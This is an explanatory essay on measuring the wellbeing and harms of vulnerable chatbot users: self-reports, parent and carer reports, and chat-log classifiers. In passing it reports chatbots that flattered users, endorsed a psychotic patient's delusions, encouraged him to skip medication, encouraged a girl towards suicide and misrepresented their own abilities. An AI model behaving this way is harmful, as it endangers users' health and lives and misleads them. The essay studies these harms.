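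Since the early 1980s, many researchers have treated acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes" whatever the question, as a trait of people with intellectual disabilities. Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues (2022), in *The adaptation of self-report measures*, reviewed 49 studies and found conflicting evidence on whether acquiescence is more common in this group or increases as intellectual ability falls. *Questioning the answer* presents the rival view that answers may depend as much on how the interviewer asks as on who is answering. For instance, an interviewer who repeats a question after hearing "no" implies that "no" was wrong. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* cites research in which more demanding questions drew more biased answers. If the questions are part of the problem, researchers should try rewriting them before they exclude anyone.

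The textbook remedy for acquiescence is to mix positive and negative statements, so that someone who agrees with everything contradicts herself. But negatives are hard to follow, and Kooijmans and colleagues advise against them for this group. They found better support for other changes:

- Offer no more than three answers to people with mild to moderate disabilities.
- Include "don't know", so that nobody has to guess.
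- Split a graded question into two steps, with a yes or no first and then "a little" or "a lot".
- Tie the period to an event the person remembers.

Asking for an example is another way to check an answer, but it works only for people who can put one into words.

Kooijmans, van Langen and colleagues (2024), in *Does adapting a self-report instrument to improve its cognitive accessibility*, tested several such changes on 30 questions about everyday skills. The original version asked people to judge three things in one answer: whether they could do something, whether they needed help, and how often they did it. The new version asked about ability first and frequency second, in simpler words and with pictures. Eighteen adults with mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning took part. The share of answers that showed good understanding rose from 65% to 86%, and the share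 of scores that matched the person's own explanation rose from 71% to 88%. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the same people answered both versions. The researchers who judged the answers had also conducted the interviews, so they knew which version they were scoring.

That study was about skills, but accessible wording can also help surveys about feelings include people they would otherwise miss. *Why ask them?* (Kooijmans, 2025) cites a comparison in which 83% of people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities responded to an accessible measure of loneliness, compared with 25% for a less accessible one.

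For a chatbot study, an interviewer could show a picture of the app and ask, "Since your sister's visit on Sunday, have you felt lonely?", offering "yes", "no" and "don't know" as answers. After a yes, the interviewer would ask "A little or a lot?" and then "What happened the last time you felt like that?" The same steps would work for "Has the chatbot upset you?"

### Psychosis and mania

Someone with psychosis or mania may understand a question and still give a misleading answer because of impaired insight, a reduced ability to recognise that one is ill or that an experience is a symptom. Mania often brings energy, confidence and little desire for sleep, which can feel like excellent health. A person's wellbeing score may then rise as the illness gets worse, and wording the questions more simply won't correct this.

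*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, which he described as "the only person that understands me". Its replies endorsed his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His clinicians switched him to a long-acting injection and agreed limits on his chatbot use. Over about three months his delusions became less intense, and he began to say that the chatbot had misled him.

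On a questionnaire at the start, he would probably have said that the chatbot had made his life better. But people rarely lose insight all at once or on every subject. The man was wrong about the coded messages, yet his remark about Noah was good evidence of how alone he felt. He could probably also have said how long he had slept and whether he had taken his tablets, although he might have hidden the skipped doses.

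It is therefore better to ask people in his position about particular events than to ask them to judge their own health. Examples are "How many hours did you sleep last night?", "Have you stopped or changed a medicine after talking to the chatbot?" and "Has it told you anything that nobody else knows?" Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest that clinicians ask about hours of daily use, secrecy and reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. A question about mood is still useful if researchers read the answer alongside the others, since "I feel wonderful" after three hours' sleep is a warning sign. Asking again after recovery would show whether the person's view has changed.

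### Depression

Depression raises the opposite worry, that people will remember the past as worse than it was. Psychologists have good evidence for a narrower claim, that people in a low mood recall unhappy events more readily than happy ones. But a depressed person who says she had a terrible month may well have had one, and people without depression misremember too. To show that depression adds its own bias, researchers have to compare daily ratings with later memories in people with and without depression.

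In one study in Coombes and colleagues' review, 100 pupils aged 9 to 16 kept headache diaries and later answered questions about the same period. Their later answers exaggerated how intense the headaches had been and how long they had lasted. The researchers examined depression and anxiety as possible causes, but the review reports only younger age and more severe headaches as predictors of error. This is weak evidence about depression, because the participants were schoolchildren describing headaches and the reviewers gave the study only 50% for quality. It does show that people can exaggerate past suffering without being depressed.

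If there is a negative bias, it will matter most when mood changes during a study. Suppose a woman's daily loneliness ratings average 6 out of 10 in March and 5 in April. At the end of March she is depressed and remembers the month as a 7. By the end of April her mood has lifted, and she correctly remembers a 5. Her loneliness fell by one point in the daily ratings but by two in her memory. If she began using a chatbot on 1 April, researchers who relied on her memory could credit the chatbot with the extra point, which came from her change of mood.

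At her lowest, she might also say that the chatbot had not improved her life, because nothing could. It would be better to ask her "How lonely do you feel right now, from 0 to 10?" every evening, and also before and after some of her conversations with it.

### Dementia

Researchers often grade dementia with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a test of memory and other mental abilities scored from 0 to 30, where lower scores mean worse impairment. *Associations Between Mobile Health Technology use and Self-rated Quality of Life* cites evidence that the QoL-AD, a common quality-of-life questionnaire, is reliable and valid for people who score above 10, which is roughly the boundary between moderate and severe dementia. The manual for another questionnaire, the DEMQOL, also limits self-report to mild and moderate dementia, according to *Factors associated with change over time in quality of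 life*. *Goal-oriented cognitive rehabilitation in early-stage dementia* reports that the DEMQOL's test-retest reliability in that range is 0.76.

Many people who can't remember what they had for breakfast can still give stable answers about how their life feels. A cut-off score is only a guide, since one person who scores 8 may manage a simple question while another who scores 14 may not. A practice question can help show who is able to answer.

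People with dementia often don't rate their own quality of life lower as the disease becomes more severe. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, carers' ratings on the patients' behalf fell as dementia worsened, while the patients' own ratings showed no significant difference. *Disease severity accounts for minimal variance of quality of life*, a study of 307 people with dementia and their carers, also found no significant link between severity and self-rated quality of life.

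The patients' answers may still be meaningful, since the patients may have adjusted to their condition or may care more about company and comfort than about memory. Some may also be unaware of what they have lost. In the study of 307 pairs, researchers gave the main self-report questionnaires only to people with mild or moderate dementia, which made any link with severity harder to detect.

The DEMQOL's format would suit a chatbot study. An interviewer reads out questions about the past week, and the person chooses from four answers between "a lot" and "not at all". "In the last week, have you felt lonely?" would work in this form. The interviewer should ask questions about the chatbot itself straight after a conversation, with the device still in view, such as "You were talking to this just now. Did you enjoy it?"

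### Who has the final say?

Even if a person understands the question, remembers the week and answers frankly, her answer may not settle whether her life is going well. Besides the accuracy of her answer, there is the question of authority, meaning whose judgement should settle the matter, and people can disagree about that even when nobody has made a factual mistake.

The case for the person's own verdict begins with subjective accounts of wellbeing, which hold that how well someone's life goes depends on her own attitudes, such as whether she enjoys it or is satisfied with it by her own standards. On these accounts, if a widower values his evening talks with a chatbot and judges his life better for them, an observer who finds this sad has not shown that he is worse off. Objective accounts hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they value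 them, so the widower could be content and still be missing something important. No measurement can decide between these accounts, and Kooijmans points out that quality of life has no objective gold standard against which to check either the person or the observer.

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, any child who can form a view also has a legal right to express it in all matters affecting them. Adults must give that view due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but they don't have to follow it. Forming a view takes less ability than using a five-point scale reliably, so a child whose scores are too erratic for statistical analysis may still have this right.

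Children may fill in a study's questionnaires without getting to say what they think of the programme being tested. *Children's participation in the development and evaluation of parent-led interventions*, a 2026 review of mental health programmes, found that 12 of 16 studies involved children only by having them complete outcome measures, and didn't collect their opinions of the programmes. A chatbot study could make the same mistake if it scored a girl's loneliness every week and never asked what she liked or disliked about the chatbot.

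Another reason to defer to people's own reports is that observers make mistakes. Kooijmans, van Langen and colleagues cite several studies in which children and adults with intellectual disabilities rated their own quality of life higher than did people answering on their behalf. An outsider may notice what a disability prevents and overlook the life the person has built around it. Similarly, someone who sees a disabled man talking to a chatbot every evening may notice only that he is without human company.

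The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credence. Researchers may risk this when they replace a person's answers with someone else's without explaining why. *Adapting Measures of Anxiety and Mood Disorders for Use with Autistic Adults* found 12 cases in which researchers had changed who answered a questionnaire, for instance by giving parents an anxiety or depression scale designed for self-report. In most cases they gave no explicit reason. Researchers who did this with chatbot users could miss complaints as well as praise.

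There are also good reasons not to treat every person's verdict on their own wellbeing as final, and some defenders of subjective accounts accept them. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that a person's satisfaction with her life determines her wellbeing only if she is adequately informed and her standards are her own.

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't get, and these adaptive preferences cast doubt on whether the standards behind a person's report are her own. A lonely teenager may be satisfied with a chatbot because she has given up on making friends. Her report is accurate, but it reflects how little she has come to expect. An evaluator could easily abuse this argument to dismiss any disabled person who says that life is good. Applying it fairly requires evidence about the individual, such as the teenager using the chatbot much less after she joined a club and made friends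 there.

Dependence can affect what people think and what they dare to say. At a Dutch residential care organisation, young people on the client council doubted a survey that showed high satisfaction, because they suspected that care workers had influenced the answers while helping residents complete it. Kooijmans, Langdon and Moonen (2022), in *Assisting children and youth with completing self-report instruments introduces bias*, tested this with 120 residents aged 11 to 23, most of whom had a mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning. They randomly assigned the residents to answer alone, with their care worker, or with a research assistant they didn't know. Satisfaction was significantly higher in the care-worker group than in either of the others, which suggests that the bias came from who was helping.

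Residents rely on care workers for daily support and often for contact with the outside world, so criticising them can be risky. A user who is attached to a chatbot may be similarly protective of it, especially if the question appears in the chat as a message from the chatbot. The Dutch study didn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason to ask outside the app.

Impaired insight affects whether a person meets Sumner's other condition, being adequately informed. The 19-year-old gave two verdicts on Noah, and the later one seems to deserve more weight because he was less ill and knew more about how chatbots work. But his clinicians had by then spent four weekly sessions explaining that chatbots flatter users and can reinforce unsafe beliefs. He also depended on them for his care, and may have been partly telling them what they hoped to hear. A better reason to accept the later verdict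 is that it fits the facts, since the chatbot's replies had encouraged him to skip treatment he needed.

His case suggests that how much authority a person's report carries should depend on what it is about. He was the best judge of whether Noah's company comforted him, but not of whether his medicine was poison. An evaluator who sets aside someone's verdict should be able to explain why this person can't judge this matter at this time, beyond saying that she is fourteen or that he has psychosis.

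### Answering without a parent watching

A teenager may be able to answer but keep quiet because her mother is in the room. Müller (2019) notes in *Capturing Multiple Perspectives in a Multi-actor Survey* that in some surveys, parents are present at more than half of the interviews with minors. Earlier studies consistently found that young people report less delinquent and risky behaviour when a parent is there. Coombes and colleagues include a telephone survey of 12- to 17-year-olds in which 8.3% reported current smoking to an automated system and 4.5% to a human interviewer.

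Müller's own results are more reassuring. She followed German children aged 8 to 15 and their parents over several years, comparing the same pairs with and without the parent present at the child's interview. She found no effect of the parent's presence on how much their answers differed about the child's problem behaviour or their conflicts with each other. This may be because parents already know about quarrels at home, so the child has little to hide. Chatbot use is often more like smoking in this respect, since most of the young Americans who asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

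Children may also give inaccurate answers on a screen. In a study of 104 children with asthma and their parents, more than half of the children reported using their inhalers over 25% more than electronic counters on the devices recorded. The gap was widest when the children answered questions on a computer. Children may answer frankly on a computer only if they trust that nobody who could tell them off will see their answers.

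Young people also have an interest in privacy for its own sake. For *Technology matters*, Firth, Aicardi and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people aged 13 to 18 about a proposed AI tool that would analyse how parents talk about their children. The participants wanted to know who would have access to their data and for how long. They also doubted that all parents would describe their children accurately, because some fear being judged and others don't know how their child feels.

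Parents can consent to a study without getting access to their child's answers. Researchers can show parents the questions beforehand and let the child answer alone on her own device. The Dutch experiment suggests that a younger child who needs help is better off getting it from a stranger than from someone she depends on. Researchers may have to break confidentiality if a child appears to be in immediate danger. They should explain this before the first question, so that the child can decide what to tell them.

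## What can parents, carers and teachers report?

Researchers who question teenagers in private can also question their parents separately, as the Pew Research Center did in its autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 American teenagers and a parent of each. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teenager did. Of the other parents, 18% said their teenager didn't, and about three in ten of all parents weren't sure.

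The 13-point gap has more to do with parents' uncertainty than with underestimation. Among parents who gave a definite answer, about 74% said yes, compared with 64% of teenagers. These are totals for each group, so they don't show how many parents were right about their own child. The share of teenage users whose parent knew could be anywhere from 23% to 80%, depending on how closely answers matched within families.

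In an older survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, only 37% of parents whose teenagers used generative AI thought their child used it, and another 40% weren't sure, according to Axios' *AI's parent-teen knowledge gap* (2024). Parents have had time to learn more since then, and more than nine in ten of those in Pew's survey had heard of chatbots.

What parents know depends partly on whether they ask. Roughly four in ten of the parents Pew surveyed had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. Parents in households earning under $30,000 a year were less likely to have done so than those in higher-income households (43% against 56%). Higher-income parents were also more likely to say that their teenager used chatbots, but this difference may partly reflect how much parents know about their teenager's use. A study that relied on parents could therefore mistake families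 that talk more about chatbots for families whose teenagers use them heavily.

### What parents think teenagers do with AI

Common Sense Media's 2026 surveys suggest the opposite error, with parents overestimating how many teenagers use AI for companionship. In *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*, Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026) surveyed 557 parents and 539 teenagers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. They found that 20% of parents thought teenagers used AI for companionship, while 5% of teenagers said they did. For personal advice, the figures were 33% and 18%. Parents underestimated more routine uses, with 39% mentioning searching for information, compared with 56% of teenagers who did it. A sister survey in the United States found the same pattern, with 23% of parents and 8% of young people naming companionship, according to Business Insider's *Here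 are 3 big ways that parents and youth differ on AI*.

Parents appear to miss much of their own children's AI use and to overestimate how many teenagers use AI for company. The companionship figures are weak evidence about what any parent knows, though, because the European survey sampled parents and teenagers separately, so parents' answers could not be compared with their own children's. The Lisbon Council think tank's chart, *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use (2026)*, describes the parents' answers as being about "their children", but the original report's caption refers to what parents think "kids and teens" do.

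If the question was about teenagers in general, the two percentages aren't comparable. If every parent correctly believed that one teenager in twenty uses AI for company, all of them could truthfully say that teenagers use it that way, and the survey would show 100% of parents against 5% of teenagers. Della Volpe and colleagues suggest that parents may be absorbing a public story about AI replacing people. That is plausible, but it concerns what parents believe about teenagers in general, and it gives an evaluator no reason to discount a mother who says that her own daughter talks to a chatbot every night.

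### Use that parents see and use that they miss

Most of the young Americans in the November 2025 survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. McBain and colleagues report that 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. They found no significant difference in disclosure between age groups, but only 23 of the users were aged 12 to 14, too few to rule out a difference.

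McBain and colleagues contrast this with a government survey in which parents and teenagers largely agreed about the medical care the teenager had received. Parents usually arrange a doctor's appointment and often drive their child there, but a teenager can open a chatbot without help. The figures also suggest that researchers should question friends more often. In *Parents think they know how kids use AI. They don't*, a BBC article reprinted by BusinessGhana, a 16-year-old recalled a friend who talked to AI all the time, laughing and typing on his phone while the others sat beside him.

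In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) looked at which uses parents notice. They collected posts written between January 2023 and July 2026 about young people's use of AI companions, drawn from parenting and teenage forums on Reddit. They then had a language model label the subjects of each post.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' posts (1,489) | Parents' posts (139) |
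|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

The researchers explain the pattern by what someone outside the conversation can notice. Hours of late-night use are noticeable at home, so parents raise dependence almost as often as teenagers do. Explicit messages stand out when a parent scrolls through a log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend has no visible signs outside the chat and looks like any other conversation in the log, so parents overlook it. Even when parents and teenagers described the same thing, they described different aspects of it. Parents wrote about sexual content but hardly ever about love or partnership, and their accounts largely left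 out loneliness, which was prominent in the teenagers' accounts.

A simpler explanation also fits the data. Parents tend to post on these forums because a discovery or a crisis has alarmed them. A father who knows that his daughter talks to ChatGPT about her friends, and isn't worried, has little reason to write about it. The parents and teenagers who posted also had no connection to each other, and some of the parents had much younger children. So the table shows what worries parents enough to post, and only indirectly what they know. To measure what parents know, a study would have to ask each parent what their child uses the chatbot for and compare the answer with the child's own or with the log.

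Some parents did not understand what they had found, and a few were unsure whether their child was talking to a program or a person. Parents named companion apps in 24% of their posts, compared with 49% of the teenagers' posts, although both groups mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about equally often. A parent who has seen a companion app's icon many times may therefore sincerely answer no to a questionnaire that asks about "AI companions".

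### How well informants agree in general

Achenbach and colleagues (1987) pooled 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986 and found low-to-moderate agreement between different people's reports of young people's mental health, according to *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*. The average correlation was 0.60 between people in similar roles, such as two parents. It was 0.28 between people in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher, and 0.22 between young people's own reports and those of others.

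De Los Reyes and colleagues (2015) covered 341 later studies and also found average agreement of 0.28, according to *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*. Agreement was 0.30 for externalising problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking, and 0.25 for internalising problems, such as anxiety and sadness. The gap may be small because, though other people can see a fight but not a worry, a mother doesn't see a fight that happens at school.

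Agreement is somewhat higher when parents and adolescents fill in matching versions of one questionnaire. *Cross-Informant Agreement on the Child Behavior Checklist for Youths*, a meta-analysis of 169 studies of a widely used list of problems, gives correlations of 0.33 to 0.40 between parents and young people, 0.18 to 0.35 between parents and teachers, and 0.19 to 0.32 between teachers and young people. ASEBA, the checklist's publisher, reports similar figures from more than 20 societies in *Parent-Youth and Parent-Teacher Agreement on Children's Mental Health Problems in Many Societies*, with averages of 0.45 for parents and young people and 0.29 for parents and teachers.

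A correlation near 0.3 means that knowing a mother's rating of her daughter only slightly improves a guess at the daughter's own rating. The two sets of ratings share about 9% of their variation (0.3² = 0.09). Among 100 children, if scores follow a bell curve, about seven of the 20 rated most troubled by their parents would also be among the 20 who rate themselves most troubled. Chance alone would produce an overlap of four. At 0.60, the correlation between two parents' ratings, the overlap would be about ten.

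Parents and children disagree most about the children whom researchers most want to find. In this example, the children's own list leaves out 13 of the 20 whom the parents consider most troubled, but adds only 13 of the other 80. ASEBA likewise notes that informants disagree much more often about who has a clinically high score than about who is in the normal range.

Parents may also know more about teenagers in general than about their own teenager. In ASEBA's figures, the average rating that a society's parents gave each item correlated at 0.85 with the average rating its young people gave, because both groups rated the same problems as common or rare. Within individual pairs of parent and child, the correlation was only 0.33. A parent who knows little about her son's moods can therefore fill in a believable questionnaire by describing a typical boy of his age.

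These correlations don't show who is right. They also don't show who reports more problems, because two people's scores can correlate perfectly even when one person's are always higher. In every society that ASEBA covers, young people reported more problems than their parents did, and teachers reported the fewest in almost all of them. If an evaluator switched from self-reports to parents' reports halfway through a study, the scores would probably improve even if the young people's problems hadn't changed.

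### Why people disagree about the same child

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people behave in different places. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* classifies informants by where they observe and by whether they are describing themselves or someone else. A parent observes at home and a teacher in the classroom, while only the young person is present in both. Teachers spend hours seeing how well pupils concentrate, and in studies that the paper on the Brief Problem Monitor cites, parents and teachers agreed most about attention (0.38 to 0.44) and least about internalising problems (0.21).

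Parents and teachers don't see late-night chatbot use. If the London girl's teachers had filled in a questionnaire, they might have reported that she was tired and falling behind. Her parents might have reported that her bedroom door was closed. Both reports would have been correct, but neither her teachers nor her parents would have had a reason to connect what they saw with a chatbot.

Researchers often ask only one person anyway. *Measurement issues in longitudinal studies of mental health problems in children*, a review of research on children with neurodevelopmental disorders such as autism, found that just 12.2% of studies used several informants. In another 8.2%, the children were young enough to justify relying on one. The reviewers rated the remaining 79.6% at high risk of bias because a relevant perspective was missing.

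Informants also have different thresholds for what counts as a problem. A teacher compares a pupil with hundreds of others of the same age, while a mother may have only an older brother to compare her with. If a questionnaire asks whether a girl is "often" withdrawn, the two may give different answers about the same behaviour. Berkane and colleagues cite a study of AI companions in which parents treated a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, whereas experts on child development looked for patterns over time. A parent with that threshold could report serious harm after one bad message but miss a gradual retreat from friends.

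Concealment is a more awkward cause, because young people hide some things more than others. In the Pew Research Center (2026) survey, only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, the only listed use that a majority objected to. Yet 12% of the teenagers used chatbots for this, and 16% used them for casual conversation. A teenager who expects to lose her phone if her parents find out has good reason to delete the chat, and one parent in Berkane and colleagues' collection knew that a daughter was doing so. Parents' reports will therefore be least complete in the families where parents disapprove most.

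The informant's own state can also affect the report. Depressed parents tend to report more problems in their children. Many psychologists have suspected them of exaggerating, but the children may really have more problems, because families share genes, money troubles and quarrels. A parent who has experienced depression may also recognise it in a child sooner than others do.

To separate these explanations, researchers need an independent measure of the child, such as ratings by trained observers who know nothing about the parent. The psychologist John Richters reviewed the evidence in 1992 and concluded that it did not establish distortion, largely because studies lacked an adequate measure of this kind. Some later studies found a modest bias, but its size remains in dispute. *Cross-informant ratings on emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali adolescents* found that family stress and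 conflict were associated with disagreement between informants, but did not examine parents' mental illness and recommends that others do so.

An evaluator should keep a depressed father's report despite this evidence, but also measure his mood and check whether his account changes with it. If he says in March that the chatbot has made his son withdrawn, and in May that the boy is fine, the son may have recovered, or the father's depression may have lifted.

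### Hindsight after a crisis

A parent's account can also change because of what happened later. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a historical episode had ended. They judged that ending to have been more likely from the start than did people who had not been told. Similarly, parents whose child has been in hospital can come to see a closed door, which meant nothing to them a few months earlier, as an early sign.

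Hindsight can also add information. The London girl's parents could describe a week without sleep because they had just lived through it, and they then learned from the log of three months of conversations they had known little about. Their account of the week was probably accurate. If someone had then asked them whether she had become more distant during those three months, their answer would have been much harder to trust, because they knew what she had been doing in her room.

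Crises distort parents' reports even when everyone's memory is perfect, because parents search phones after something has gone wrong. One parent in Berkane and colleagues' study found an AI companion app this way after an incident of self-harm. Suppose 30 of every 100 teenagers have such an app, whether or not they ever come to harm. Suppose also that parents who search after a crisis find all 30, while other parents know of only six in every 100. In a survey, parents would then report the app five times as often for teenagers who had been in crisis, even though the app had nothing to do with the crisis.

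A lawsuit adds other pressures. Parents who sue a chatbot company have to argue that its product caused the harm, and the company has as much reason to blame an earlier illness or trouble at home. Lawyers on each side choose which messages and memories to present. Parents also retell the story to relatives, doctors, lawyers and perhaps journalists, and the order of events can become neater with each telling. Testifying under oath discourages lying but doesn't correct a sincere memory that has changed. Cross-examination can expose some errors. A parent's grief is no reason to assume that their account is wrong.

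The best check is something an informant wrote before the outcome. A text to a grandmother in April saying "she's up all night again" is stronger evidence than the same statement in a later interview, because the sender didn't know what would follow. Emails to the school and notes from a doctor's appointment serve the same purpose. A planned study should question parents at fixed intervals from the start, so that some answers predate any crisis.

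### Carers and relatives of adults

In dementia, carers usually rate the person's quality of life lower than the person does, and the gap can widen as the disease progresses. A wife may be comparing her husband with the man he was ten years ago, while he is thinking about whether today was pleasant. She may also know about losses he has forgotten. Her own exhaustion may affect her rating too, since depressed or overburdened carers tend to give lower ratings. As in the dispute about depressed parents, it is hard to tell how much the carer's state distorts the rating, because looking after someone who is doing badly is also more exhausting.

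The wording of the question can separate some of these possibilities. A researcher can ask the wife "How would your husband rate his life?" or "How would you rate your husband's life?" Both produce proxy reports, but she answers the first by predicting what he would say and the second by giving her own judgement. If researchers don't specify which they want, some carers will do one and some the other, and the average will be hard to interpret. While the husband can still answer simple questions, researchers can compare his answers with her predictions to see how well she knows his mind, which is useful to know before the disease leaves her as the only source.

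Carers may also be unfamiliar with chatbots. *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving* reports that of 1,300 American carers, 44% had heard of AI chatbots but didn't use them and 14% had never heard of them. A carer who has never heard of chatbots may hear a voice from the tablet and think her husband is on the phone. She can still say whether he smiles during the conversation, asks for it again or is agitated afterwards, and observations like these may be the only evidence available in severe dementia.

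In psychosis and mania, relatives often notice changes before the ill person thinks anything is wrong. Lost sleep is one of the most common early signs of mania, and a partner in the same bed will notice it. Before a first episode of psychosis, relatives more often describe withdrawal, such as when someone stops answering friends, gives up a hobby or eats alone. Secrecy is a less certain sign, but a relative can observe it without knowing the reason for it, for example when the person turns the screen away, changes a password or becomes angry when someone comes in.

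These signs are a good reason to ask questions, but they are weak evidence that a young person is developing psychosis. Suppose one in every 1,000 young chatbot users is developing psychosis and has become withdrawn, while 200 of the other 999 are withdrawn for ordinary reasons such as exams or a break-up. If every family reported the withdrawal, only one of the 201 reports would be about a user developing psychosis. Many healthy teenagers also stay up late and guard their phones.

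More specific questions help. A partner can usually tell insomnia from the start of mania if an interviewer asks "How was he the next day?", because insomnia leaves people tired. Relatives can also date a change by linking it to a birthday or holiday, which the ill person may be unable to do. But a delusion that someone confides only to a chatbot may be far advanced before the family learns about it.

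### Choosing questions for an informant

Parents can observe some of the American Psychological Association's warning signs of problematic AI use in teenagers, as listed by BusinessGhana, but can only guess at others, so the choice of sign matters. A parent can see that a teenager's school, sleep or friendships are suffering, or that he becomes very distressed when the service is unavailable. She can hear him call the AI his best friend, if he says it in front of her. But she has to guess whether he is using it to avoid hard conversations. The same division between what a parent can observe and what she must guess applies to most of the constructs that matter in chatbot research.

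| Construct | What an informant can report | What an informant can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Late nights, early rising and energy the next day, if they share a home | What the person was doing in a closed room |
| Daily functioning | Attendance, schoolwork, meals, washing, spending | How much effort it took to keep up |
| Social contact | Visits, cancelled plans, time with the family | Friendships online, or whether company relieved loneliness |
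| Emotional reliance | Neglected obligations, distress during an outage | How attached the person feels |
| Loneliness and suicidal thoughts | Remarks, tears, visible self-harm | That the feelings are absent because nobody has seen a sign |
| Psychosis and mania | Changes in speech, sleep and behaviour, and roughly when they began | Private beliefs and voices |
| The chatbot's replies | Messages the informant has read | Whether those messages are typical of the whole log |

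Parents' reports need the most caution when they concern suicidal thoughts. A parent's report that her son has talked about dying is a reason to act at once, but a report that he seems fine can't rule out danger. One parent in Berkane and colleagues' study found out only by reading their daughter's chat history that a chatbot had encouraged her towards suicide.

For everything in the middle column, informants, like users, do best with questions about recent, countable events, such as "On how many nights last week did you see her awake after midnight?" A mother is even less able than her daughter to answer "Has the chatbot made her worse?", because the daughter knows what the chatbot wrote.

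## What do chat logs and usage records show?

The daughter knows what the chatbot wrote, but she won't remember the exact wording of thousands of messages or when each one arrived. A log records both. It can also contain things the user told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Interviewing her parents before her death could not have revealed what was in the log. They knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first put it down to her job hunt.

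The simplest logs contain only times and counts. They can show that someone was active at 3 a.m. on nine nights in a row, but not whether she was studying or in despair. Full-text logs contain what the user and the AI wrote. Account data includes details such as age and subscription. People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used this right to collect the histories of 300 users. A ChatGPT export includes every stored conversation, the time of each message and the model that replied, along with the user's profile, uploaded files and ratings of replies.

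### How a log becomes a percentage

Hundreds of thousands of messages are too many to read closely, so researchers write down what they are looking for and use a program called a classifier to label the messages or conversations that contain it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of this process in unusual detail. The study used 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families.

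The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 53 kinds of message, which they cut to 28. Each has a written definition with examples of what counts and what doesn't. "Delusional thinking", for instance, requires genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible, and excludes jokes, fiction and common beliefs such as astrology. These definitions strongly affect the results. Under this one, the London girl's questions about past lives might not have counted, but a claim that she had supernatural powers would have.

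A language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each definition, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most definitions, but required at least a 9 for self-harm and violence. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The short context can also cause misses, because a reply like "yes, tonight" is hard to interpret if the question came ten messages earlier.

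To check the labels, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves without seeing the program's labels. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Overall, kappa was 0.57 between the program and the researchers' majority rating, and 0.61 among the researchers, so the program agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But the program did poorly on some labels. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its own abilities, the program's kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance.

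Two researchers also read every message that the program flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. This removed the false alarms from both counts, but it didn't show how many suicidal messages the program had missed, for example because the person used a euphemism.

The last step is to decide what to count, because different counts of the same records can give very different impressions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to records of the paid research studies they had completed online. Of these people, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but such help appeared in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions.

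Counting by message gives the most weight to whoever writes the most. One person supplied 31% of the messages in Moore and colleagues' study. For their main chart, Moore and colleagues averaged within each person first, which gives everyone the same weight.

Counting flagged users instead of flagged messages makes heavy users look more distressed than they are. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and one flag is enough to count the user. If the errors are independent, someone who sends ten messages a week has about a 1% chance of being wrongly counted that week, while someone who sends 500 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Researchers could then conclude that heavy users are more distressed when they only send more messages. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the same bias for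 long conversations and includes an analysis that adjusts for it.

### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures from logs come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
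| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

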